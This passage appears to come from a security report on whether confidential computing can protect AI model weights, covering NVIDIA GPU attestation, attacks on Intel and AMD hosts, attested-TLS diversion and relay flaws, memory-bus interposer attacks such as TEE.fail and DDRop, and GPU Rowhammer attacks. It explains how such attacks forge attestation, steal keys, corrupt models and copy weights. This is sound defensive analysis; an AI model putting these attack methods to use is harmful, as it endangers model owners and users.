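Customers may not realize how much the threat models leave out. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article, found that NVIDIA, Intel and AMD don't prominently disclose that their threat models exclude physical attacks. All three also promote the technology for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. Many companies that use TEEs publicly describe the protection wrongly or unclearly.

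### A session from power-on to the first prompt

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), specifies a host processor from Intel with TDX or from AMD with SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP. The operator first starts a confidential virtual machine on that processor, then assigns a GPU to the virtual machine.

When the GPU powers on, several small security processors inside it start in sequence. Each checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware before letting it run. Some boards add a separate security chip at the beginning of the chain. Gu, Valdez and colleagues couldn't observe how the last processor, called SEC2, starts, because this happens entirely inside the GPU. A valid signature proves that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but not that it is up to date or free of flaws, which is one reason for attestation.

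The GPU then closes its firewall. It reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region that the host can't read, and it hides most of its control registers, the locations through which software adjusts the chip's settings. To test this, the team read all 4.2 million register locations on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. About 333,000 locations returned actual values in normal mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of locations returned zero, but this percentage overstates the firewall's effect because most locations returned an error in normal mode and so revealed nothing there either. Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to know what all 1,042 of the locations that are still readable do, and the team asked the company to explain them.

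Next, NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, establishes a master secret with the GPU. Both derive 44 keys from it. Twelve are for the GPU's security and control processors. The other 32 are for eight copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU's memory. There are separate keys for data entering and leaving the GPU, and for ordinary programs and the operating system.

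Before using the GPU, the customer needs to know that it is genuine and correctly configured. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory, and the attestation works as follows:

1. A checking program in the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, which links the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver supplies a false one.
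2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 records, which contain fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
4. The program gets the correct fingerprints from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report.
5. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

Attestation removes the need to trust the operator, but it relies heavily on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, vouches for its key and supplies the reference values.

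The host processor separately attests to the confidential virtual machine. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, an evaluation on Google's cloud by the security company CENSUS, used services from Intel and NVIDIA to examine both the virtual machine and the GPU. A careful model owner would have the key management system check both attestations before it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The confidential virtual machine uses this key to decrypt the weights in its own protected memory. An H100 can't read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights again with one of the session keys and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them into the GPU's protected region. Each message also depends on a counter that increases every time, so if the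 host resends an old message, it fails the integrity check. Prompts reach the GPU in the same way, and answers return by the reverse path. The GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before another customer uses it.

### Testing the paths between host and GPU

Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined six paths that carry data or commands between the host and an H100. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record what it sent, replaced an encryption library with their own version to see which keys the closed-source parts used, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could.

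| Path | What was protected | What the host could still learn or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents of commands and replies | Message sizes and sequence numbers |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Contents | How long each transfer took |
| Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Contents of working commands | Setup commands, which it could read but not forge |
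| Commands to wipe GPU memory | Commands, against alteration | The text of the commands; the signals that report completion |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents | A counter showing when a new report arrived |
| CUDA programs and their data | Data encrypted with session keys | Largely unknown |

The researchers did not recover the encrypted contents in any of these tests. They found that message sizes could reveal with high accuracy what type of command the driver was sending, though they gave no figure. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. They concluded on their conference slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They recommended encrypting the queue information as well, and either making every command take the same time or adding random variation to the timing.

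The unprotected completion signals are more worrying in principle, because a host that could fake one might interfere with how a GPU's memory is wiped. The team called this a possible risk but didn't demonstrate an attack.

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, so the last path in the table carries the weights and prompts and matters most to a model's owner. Independent evidence is most limited for this path because outsiders can inspect it least. The team saw the CUDA software encrypting data with the right keys, but had to speculate about how it protects the commands that start each program.

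Encryption still blocks an easier attack. Other researchers had reconstructed neural networks by recording unencrypted traffic on the memory and PCIe connections (PCIe is the standard link between a host and a GPU). An eavesdropper on an H100's PCIe link now gets encrypted data and some timing information.

The tests in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* used a server with eight H100s, but the system let the team use only one at a time in confidential mode. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA, and later drivers may behave differently.

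### From one GPU to a rack

A frontier model doesn't fit on one GPU, so protecting only one GPU was of limited use to the largest developers. For Hopper, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight GPUs and four switches in one confidential virtual machine.

The Blackwell generation was supposed to eliminate bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a method in which the link hardware encrypts data as it passes, so a GPU can exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine. The GPU, the host processor and any switch between them must all support this. The software took longer. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list Blackwell support only for one GPU at a time, with a bounce buffer, and the only multi-GPU configuration they list is the eight-GPU Hopper system.

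The host processor was another obstacle. NVIDIA's earlier NVL72 racks combined Blackwell GPUs with its Grace processor, which didn't have confidential computing, according to an NVIDIA comparison table. Grace's successor, Vera, has it, and NVIDIA says that Vera protects computing across the boundary between CPU and GPU and across several processors at once.

NVIDIA says third-generation confidential computing in the Vera Rubin NVL72 "extends security across the full rack-scale platform", including the links between chips. If it works as described, someone who taps a cable inside the rack will get only encrypted data.

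These are the manufacturer's statements, and no one appears to have tested them independently. Gu, Valdez and colleagues could discuss multi-GPU protection and direct encrypted links only in theory. The published attacks on Intel and AMD hosts may not work on Vera, which has a different design, but outside researchers have had much less time to look for flaws in it.

A boundary drawn around a whole rack contains more chips that could be compromised. A GPU has to decrypt data from its neighbors before using it, so one compromised GPU could expose whatever the others send it. The customer therefore needs valid attestation from every chip. NVIDIA claims this protection only within a rack, and a 100-megawatt site would hold more than 500 racks. A developer whose training run spans many racks needs some other protection for the traffic between them.

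Companies already rely on the technology. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Apple, which plans to use NVIDIA's GPUs to expand Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone.

### TPUs and other accelerators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 accelerator TEE designs in *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. Thirty are for GPUs. Only four of the 51 come from industry: NVIDIA's H100 and schemes from Intel, AMD and Arm that extend a processor's TEE to attached devices.

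The survey includes only one design for a TPU, AccShield. It also covers ITX, Microsoft's design for an accelerator called an IPU, and several designs for neural processing units, many of which are small accelerators built into phones and other devices. Google says its Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, runs models on TPUs in a protected environment, but no outside team seems to have published an analysis of that hardware as detailed as the work on the H100.

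Wang, Huang and colleagues found that many of the 51 designs they examined don't encrypt the accelerator's memory and so can't withstand physical attacks. Most also lack something needed for reliable attestation. Source code is available for only 12, which makes the rest difficult to check.

Forty-two of the designs rely on a TEE in the host processor. NVIDIA's design requires one, but ITX and a few others can work with a processor that has no TEE.

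### Why a GPU is only as safe as its host

On an H100 system, the confidential virtual machine holds the decrypted weights before the GPU gets them. It also holds the session keys, runs the driver and checks the GPU's attestation. An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory can get the weights without breaking into the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

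Researchers have found several ways to compromise a protected virtual machine. *SKYFALL*, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, works on AMD processors. To save time, these processors predict where data will be in the cache before they finish checking its address. SKYFALL causes a wrong prediction, so the processor briefly works with leftover data from a protected virtual machine. The processor later discards the result, but the attacker can infer the data from how long instructions take.

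To use SKYFALL, an attacker must control the hypervisor, as an operator does. The researchers used it to recover the contents of a virtual machine's registers, including a disk encryption key. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they made this easier by modifying the virtual machine to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to run the machine one step at a time. SKYFALL gives very limited access to the rest of the virtual machine's memory, so it is poorly suited to copying a terabyte of weights. But a single key may be enough to obtain the weights if the attacker already has them in encrypted form, and an operator often stores the encrypted weights.

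*Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, describes a more damaging attack that requires more control. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the boot firmware and a device attached to the server, such as a graphics card. The attack interferes with the processor's startup so that part of the table protecting each virtual machine's memory is left unset. The team could then read and change that memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious virtual machine produce a valid attestation report that describes a harmless one. A key management system that trusted such a report would send the model's key to the attacker.

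The team tested Mior on one server processor from AMD's latest generation, and thinks two earlier generations may be affected. AMD doesn't ask customers to trust the boot firmware, so the attack falls within its threat model. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) had already forged attestation reports on AMD processors with a different attack, and the fix for that flaw didn't stop Mior. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also cites flaws in Intel's TDX.

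AMD has released fixes for both November attacks. The Hacker News reports that the underlying updates are dated August 12, and that AMD planned to send complete firmware to server makers in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for their server maker. AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware version, so a model's owner can refuse to release a key to a server that hasn't installed the update, though this doesn't help against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

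The researchers demonstrated both attacks on AMD server processors, not on a GPU running a large model. The attacks' relevance to GPUs is inferred from NVIDIA's design, but the inference is strong because NVIDIA's instructions have the confidential virtual machine control the GPU.

### When a connection reaches the wrong machine

Attestation shows what a machine is, but not who owns it or where it is. Ordinary TLS uses a certificate to identify a particular server. Some protocols for confidential computing, known as attested TLS, send attestation evidence in place of that certificate.

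Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that this allows a diversion attack. They built mathematical models of two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, and found that in both, an attacker on the network can redirect a connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE. All the client's checks still pass because the second machine is genuine.

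Redirection does harm only if the attacker has broken into the second machine, in which case they can read whatever the client sends, including a model's decryption key. One compromised TEE anywhere in the world could therefore endanger every connection that relies on such a protocol. A developer could lose its key to a machine in someone's private workshop even if it chose an honest operator with excellent guards.

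*TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to prove which organization a machine belongs to, argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine the attacker can physically attack. That follows from its assumptions, but attacks such as Mior suggest that diversion to an unpatched host could also be a threat, with no physical tampering beyond attaching a device.

A related problem is the relay attack, in which a client accepts evidence from one machine while exchanging data with another. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report that none of the seven methods they tested for tying the evidence to the connection during setup was secure. The attacker needs the attested machine's temporary private key. *TEE Anchor* assumes that stealing this key would require a physical attack, but Sardar and colleagues point out that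 software errors or poor random numbers could also expose it. They cite a flaw that made some AMD processors return numbers that weren't random enough.

The relay flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The same document compares this with 5.9 for FABRICKED and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison has limited value because two of the physical attacks the document lists have no score.

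The affected products include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately with AI. In September 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered both vulnerable. The draft standard's developers had withdrawn it in July, and another company, Privasys, had switched to performing attestation after the connection is established, as the researchers recommend.

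In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026), Steve Van Lare of Anjuna argues that the flaw is in how some protocols tie attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. He recommends sending secrets only after attestation is complete. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, so Van Lare has a commercial interest in this view, but the researchers' formal analysis also places the fault in the protocols rather than the chips.

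*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that checking both a server's ordinary certificate and its attestation isn't enough if the two come from different machines. It proposes holding back sensitive data until the client has verified that the attested machine created the keys for the current connection. The test ran on a confidential virtual machine from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, without a GPU.

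## Tampering experiments on server memory

Intel and AMD processors encrypt the memory of a confidential virtual machine, so someone who taps the wires to a memory module gets only scrambled data. In four experiments published in 2025 and 2026, researchers got around this protection without breaking the cipher. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory, and used it to steal keys, read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The experiments worked because server memory encryption lacks two guarantees that a customer might expect.

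### Encryption that repeats itself

Server processors use deterministic encryption for their memory. What appears on the wires depends on a key, the address where the data is stored, and the data itself:

encrypted data = E(key, address, data)

Here E is the encryption method. Because the address is one of its inputs, the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But as *TEE Anchor* explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

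Suppose a program writes zeros to one location, then ones, then zeros again. An observer on the wires can't decrypt the values, but can see that the first and third ciphertexts match. An observer who knows that the program started with zeros can infer that the third value is also zeros.

An observer can learn more when a memory location has only a few likely values. They can build a dictionary that matches each value to its encrypted form, then use it to identify what the program later reads or writes there.

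Programs that create digital signatures are a good target for this attack. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, attacked a common signing method that uses a secret random number for each signature. Anyone who learns that number can calculate the signing key. To save time, the program processes the number a few bits at a time and looks up a prepared result for each group in a small table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 2⁴ = 16 entries. An observer who recognizes the encrypted entries can tell which one the program fetched, and so learns four bits of the secret number. Programmers often write signing code to take the same time whatever the key is, which prevents timing attacks but not this one.

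Memory encryption did not always repeat itself. Intel first offered SGX, its technology for protecting a single program, on processors for personal computers. That version also mixed in a value that changed with every write:

encrypted data = E(key, address, changing value, data)

With this method, the two sets of zeros in the example would look unrelated. Intel dropped the method when it moved SGX to servers, which need to protect far more memory. Chuang and colleagues say the change raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the stronger encryption would seriously slow down a server protecting that much memory.

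### Old data that still decrypts

The other missing guarantee is freshness, meaning that memory returns the latest data written rather than an older copy. Suppose the processor writes zeros to a location and later overwrites them with ones, but an attacker stops the second write from reaching the memory module. When the processor reads the location, it gets the encrypted zeros, which decrypt correctly because the processor encrypted them itself with the same key and for the same address. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

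Storing a check value beside the data would not solve this, because the attacker can save the old check value with the old data, and the two will still match. The processor needs a record of which version is the latest, kept where the attacker can't alter it. One way to keep this record is to store a counter for each piece of memory. Processors typically move memory in 64-byte pieces, so a terabyte contains about 16 billion of them, and 8-byte counters for them all would occupy 125 gigabytes, far more than fits inside a processor. The counters could go in ordinary memory, but then the processor would have to protect them too, and each read or write would require several additional memory accesses.

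### The first cheap attacks

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped memory wires to record which addresses a protected program used. The addresses were not encrypted, and their pattern revealed information about the program's data. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for that kind of setup, far more than the newer attacks cost. The high price made the attack easy to dismiss as a laboratory exercise.

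| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, slowed down | DDR5, full speed |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| What the interposer does | Redirects reads and writes | Observes | Observes | Drops writes |
| Technologies attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
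| Main result | Access to protected memory | Theft of an attestation key | Theft of attestation and other signing keys | Access to protected memory, forged attestation |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and current servers use DDR5. In all four cases, the attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its system software. An operator has both, but a technician with a few minutes at the rack has only physical access and would need an accomplice or a separate break-in to control the software.

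Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker uses an address that the processor allows, and the interposer diverts the request to memory that should be off limits. Intel (2025) says this lets the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the attack also works on AMD servers. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and both chipmakers responded with software fixes. Battering RAM showed that those fixes did not remove the weakness in the hardware.

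WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory traffic and doesn't alter it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team used it to extract the key an Intel server uses to sign its SGX attestation reports. Anyone with this key can falsely attest that a program is running in a protected area.

Two blockchain services, Secret Network and Crust, let outsiders contribute computers to their networks and relied on these attestation reports to check that the owners couldn't read or alter other people's data. Any owner with a stolen key could have passed the check. Both services added protections after they learned of the attacks.

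Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Battering RAM and WireTap were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. About a month later, operators could no longer take this as a sign that newer machines were safe.

### TEE.fail: stealing the key that vouches for a server

TEE.fail, by the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, extended WireTap to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

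The old, second-hand equipment had limits. Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to use SGX or TDX, and the interposer could observe only one channel. The team used its control of the operating system to make the right data pass through that channel, and also had to slow the memory down. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the slowdown makes the tampering easier to notice.

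On Intel servers, every attestation depends on a signing key that Intel has certified for that processor. The team extracted this key from a server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, by observing only one signing operation. With the key, the team could sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents, on any computer. An attacker who has the key no longer needs the interposer. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but *TEE Anchor* notes that someone first has to report the compromise, and that revocation may then take time.

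The result on AMD was narrower. Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents a malicious hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory. The interposer could still read the encrypted data from the wires, and the team used it to extract a customer program's signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The team did not report stealing an AMD attestation key, and *TEE Anchor* names only Intel's technologies as examples of those that keep such keys in main memory.

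*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that the attack takes three minutes. One version of the equipment fit in a 17-inch briefcase, so an insider could plausibly carry it into a data center. The researchers also built a larger version for attackers who own the server and don't need to hide.

The researchers tested the consequences on copies of real services. One was BuilderNet, a network worth millions of dollars a month that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum cryptocurrency. An operator with a stolen key could join the network, read confidential transactions and profit by placing their own trades ahead of them. On a copy of Secret Network, the team bypassed attestation and took a server's private key from its protected memory, which gave them the master key for the entire network.

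### How an unprotected GPU can pass as protected

TEE.fail also affects confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, although the researchers didn't break into a GPU. A customer who wants to run a model privately normally checks two attestation reports, one from the host and one from the GPU. The researchers forged the host's report with the stolen Intel key and used a genuine GPU report from a different computer.

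The substitution worked because NVIDIA's report did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The customer's checks could confirm that the report came from a real NVIDIA GPU with the correct firmware, but not that this GPU would handle the customer's data. The researchers point out that the attacker doesn't need to own a GPU with confidential computing. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, confidential computing is available on the H100, H200, B100 and B200, which span two generations of data center GPUs.

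Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for confidential computing. One hosted interactive programming notebooks, and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. A chatbot user would see valid evidence of privacy even if the operator were reading every prompt.

The same deception could let an attacker steal a developer's model. If a key management system relied only on these two reports, it would send the key for the weights to a machine that the attacker fully controls. The attacker could then decrypt all the weights at once, whereas the probe attacks on GPUs recovered at most a few thousand. The researchers did not try this with a company's private model, but it follows directly from what they did. A developer could prevent it by also requiring the machine to be on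 an approved list.

NVIDIA responded that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. The team had just forged TDX's attestation, so most of the protection would have to come from the physical controls.

### DDRop: making writes disappear

DDRop is the first attack to alter traffic on DDR5 memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). De Meulemeester and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Battering RAM, needed a new approach because DDR5's different command format makes the old redirection trick impractical. Their interposer makes the memory module discard a write without alerting the processor. The old data stays in place and, without a freshness check, the processor accepts it as current.

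The memory runs at its normal speed, so there is no slowdown like the one that might have exposed TEE.fail. Someone can install the device in minutes on a single visit and carry out the rest of the attack in software. The $159 covers the parts for one system when ordering for ten, but not assembly or research. The team has published its designs and code, so another group would not have to repeat all of that research.

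The most serious results are for Intel's TDX. For each virtual machine, trusted firmware keeps an encrypted table of the physical memory it may use. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps old contents that the attacker prepared. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any part of the server's memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways. In one test, they altered the settings of a victim's virtual machine to turn on debug mode, which lets the operator read its memory unencrypted. They couldn't choose the values they wrote, because the victim's settings were encrypted under a different key and the altered data decrypted to random values. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then copied the victim's memory and restored the original settings. The victim kept running, and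 its attestation report still looked normal.

In the other test, the researchers started their own malicious virtual machine and replaced the fingerprint of its software with that of a trusted program. The Intel processor then signed a report containing the false fingerprint. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack did not need a stolen key to forge a report, because the processor itself produced the valid signature.

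Intel offers a stronger TDX setting, cryptographic integrity, which checks whether someone has altered encrypted data. It is available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it stops DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine. It does not prevent the forged fingerprint, because the attacker's virtual machine uses its own key throughout and the old data passes the check.

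The published evidence is weaker for AMD than for Intel. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, but they claim to forge attestation only for Intel TDX.

### From server memory to model weights

None of these teams extracted weights from a GPU's HBM, which has no socket for this kind of interposer. An attacker would have to get the weights from the host, either by capturing them as they pass through its memory or by stealing the key that decrypts them.

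The dictionary method behind WireTap and TEE.fail is a poor way to read weights directly. The processor encrypts memory in 128-bit blocks, each of which can hold sixteen 8-bit weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a dictionary. The method works on signing keys because it can recover them in small pieces, each with few possible values.

DDRop comes closer to exposing weights. In TDX's default mode, it gave the researchers an unencrypted copy of a virtual machine's memory. On an H100 system, the host's virtual machine holds decrypted weights while a model loads, so an operator could in principle copy them then. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not report testing this with a model, and a large model's weights might never all be in one host's memory at once. The session keys in the same memory would be a much smaller target.

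All four attacks target Intel or AMD processors, and none of the teams tested NVIDIA's Vera.

There appears to be no public report of anyone using these attacks outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker may leave little evidence. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace, and the victim in DDRop's debug test had no sign of the attack. Reports signed with a stolen attestation key also look genuine. However, someone who opens the server while an interposer is in place can find it.

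The settings also differ in how easily an attacker gets access. Some blockchain networks accept servers from strangers, as Secret Network did before WireTap, so an attacker can work on their own machine at home. In a guarded data center, an outsider would have to get past the guards and take over the host's software, while the operator already has physical access and controls that software.

### The dispute over scope

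Intel and AMD say their technologies do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel says its server memory encryption has "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and that it published this limit in 2021. It declined to assign WireTap and Battering RAM an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, and it kept its position after TEE.fail. By October 2025, the security company Fortanix had warned Intel about a possible attack similar to DDRop, in which an interposer replays old data.

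AMD took the same position in its bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and said it planned no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gave the same answer about a method that De Meulemeester and others had reported. In an email to Ars Technica, AMD added that SEV-SNP can help when someone tries to read memory chips from a server that is switched off, and that modern data centers have other layers of security.

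Under the chipmakers' threat model, the operator is responsible for physical security, so users have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues object that many services adopt TEEs precisely so that users don't have to do this. De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar argument, listing dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop requires.

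Public descriptions of the technology support the researchers on this point. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes NVIDIA as saying its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". An Anthropic post says the protected area "includes protections against physical attacks", though the design paper it wrote with Pattern Labs lists physical access among the remaining risks. Meta has made a claim similar to NVIDIA's. It said WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

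The chipmakers are right that they had documented the exclusion. But the exclusion removes much of the value of confidential computing for a developer that places its weights in another company's data center, because that company can open the server. A developer that runs its own data center loses less, since it mainly has to worry about employees and suppliers. Government orders are a problem in both cases. Ars Technica notes that it is unclear whether a government could compel a cloud provider to attack its own TEEs.

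A repair would require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Software can reduce repetition in the encrypted data by mixing a counter into every block before the processor encrypts it. The version they propose in TEE.fail adds 64 bits of counter to every 64 bits of data, doubling the memory needed. That would hide repeated values from an observer, but an old block would still decrypt correctly with its old counter. Intel says that more complete protection, including against replayed data, would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server, and that it is still looking for an acceptable balance.

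## Bit flips induced in GPU memory by software

An attacker can also tamper with memory without opening the server. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program changes stored data just by reading memory very quickly. Since 2025, researchers have used it on NVIDIA workstation GPUs, first to ruin a model's accuracy and then to take over the host. They have not reported the same result on a data center GPU with HBM, but they appear to have tested very few.

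### How reading memory can change it

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read one bit, the chip has to activate the whole row, which makes nearby rows leak a little charge. This is normally harmless because the memory refreshes every row many times a second. But if a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

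*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports flipping a bit on a GPU with as few as about 12,300 row activations. Earlier studies of ordinary computer memory found thresholds of about 139,000 for DDR3 and 10,000 for DDR4. Manufacturers have added circuits that track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early, but these circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

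The attacker can flip bits only in vulnerable cells, which are scattered unpredictably across the chip, so they first have to find one and then get data worth changing stored there. A flip changes data without revealing it, so Rowhammer mainly threatens integrity, and it threatens secrecy only if the altered data controls who can read other data.

### How one flip can ruin a model

GPUHammer, from the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate GPU with its own memory. It targeted the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, memory that sits in separate chips around the GPU. The team searched four banks (sections of a memory chip) for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips in total.

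Eight flips were enough because a single bit can change a weight enormously. Many models store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which

weight = ±2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

Here *E* is a 5-bit exponent and *m* holds the remaining digits. Most weights are small, so the top bit of *E* is 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to *E* and multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

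Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five image recognition networks. Two hit the top exponent bit and reduced the accuracy of one network, ResNet50, from 80.3% to less than 0.1%. The other two changed only *m* and had almost no effect. These were the worst results from 50 attempts per flip, each on a different weight. But for one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough on average to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

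The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the victim used a memory manager that quickly reuses freed space. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair some memory errors, was off. None of the eight bit flips was in the right position to do similar damage to 32-bit weights.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on system-level ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. This was sound advice against GPUHammer, which produced only isolated flips that ECC could correct. But ECC takes up memory and slows the GPU, so many owners leave it off. The Toronto researchers later found two cloud providers renting workstation GPUs with ECC off by default.

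### From GPU memory to the host

In April 2026, three teams showed that an ordinary program could use bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the whole computer. Their attacks (GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach) target page tables, the lists a GPU uses to find each program's data in memory. If a flip changes an entry in the attacker's own table so that it points to another page table, the attacker can edit that table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

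From there, GDDRHammer and GeForge reach the host's memory. Andrew Kwong, a coauthor of *GDDRHammer*, called the result "complete compromise of the machine," as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both attacks fail if the host's IOMMU, which restricts the host memory a device can access, is turned on. According to Schneier on Security, the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

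Tom's Hardware reports that the GeForge team produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000. It also reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most vulnerable, but could not compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), announced on April 3, describes an attack that works even with the IOMMU on. The team again used an A6000 with ECC off and found 34 flips in six banks. Nine were suitable for the attack, or about one for every three hours of searching. Gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than 20 seconds.

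With that control, the team could steal secrets as well as corrupt them. They recovered a victim's private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that used an NVIDIA encryption library. Each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, so the attacker usually missed it. The team also copied weights from a language model server. Weights are much easier to catch because they stay in memory for as long as the model runs. This attack reads them directly, whereas the probe attacks had to infer them one at a time from a noisy signal.

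The team also sabotaged models less conspicuously by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library. This reduced the accuracy of five image networks from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the tampering.

GPUBreach reached the host through NVIDIA's driver, which runs with high privileges and accepted some data from the GPU without checking it. Altering that data gave the attacker administrator (root) access. This step worked across a range of driver versions. GPUBreach also demonstrated it on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server GPU, but with simulated bit flips because it couldn't produce real ones on either.

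NVIDIA had known about GPUBreach since November 2025 and told the researchers that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The company already recommended turning on the IOMMU, which blocks the other two attacks. ECC still appeared to block all three.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

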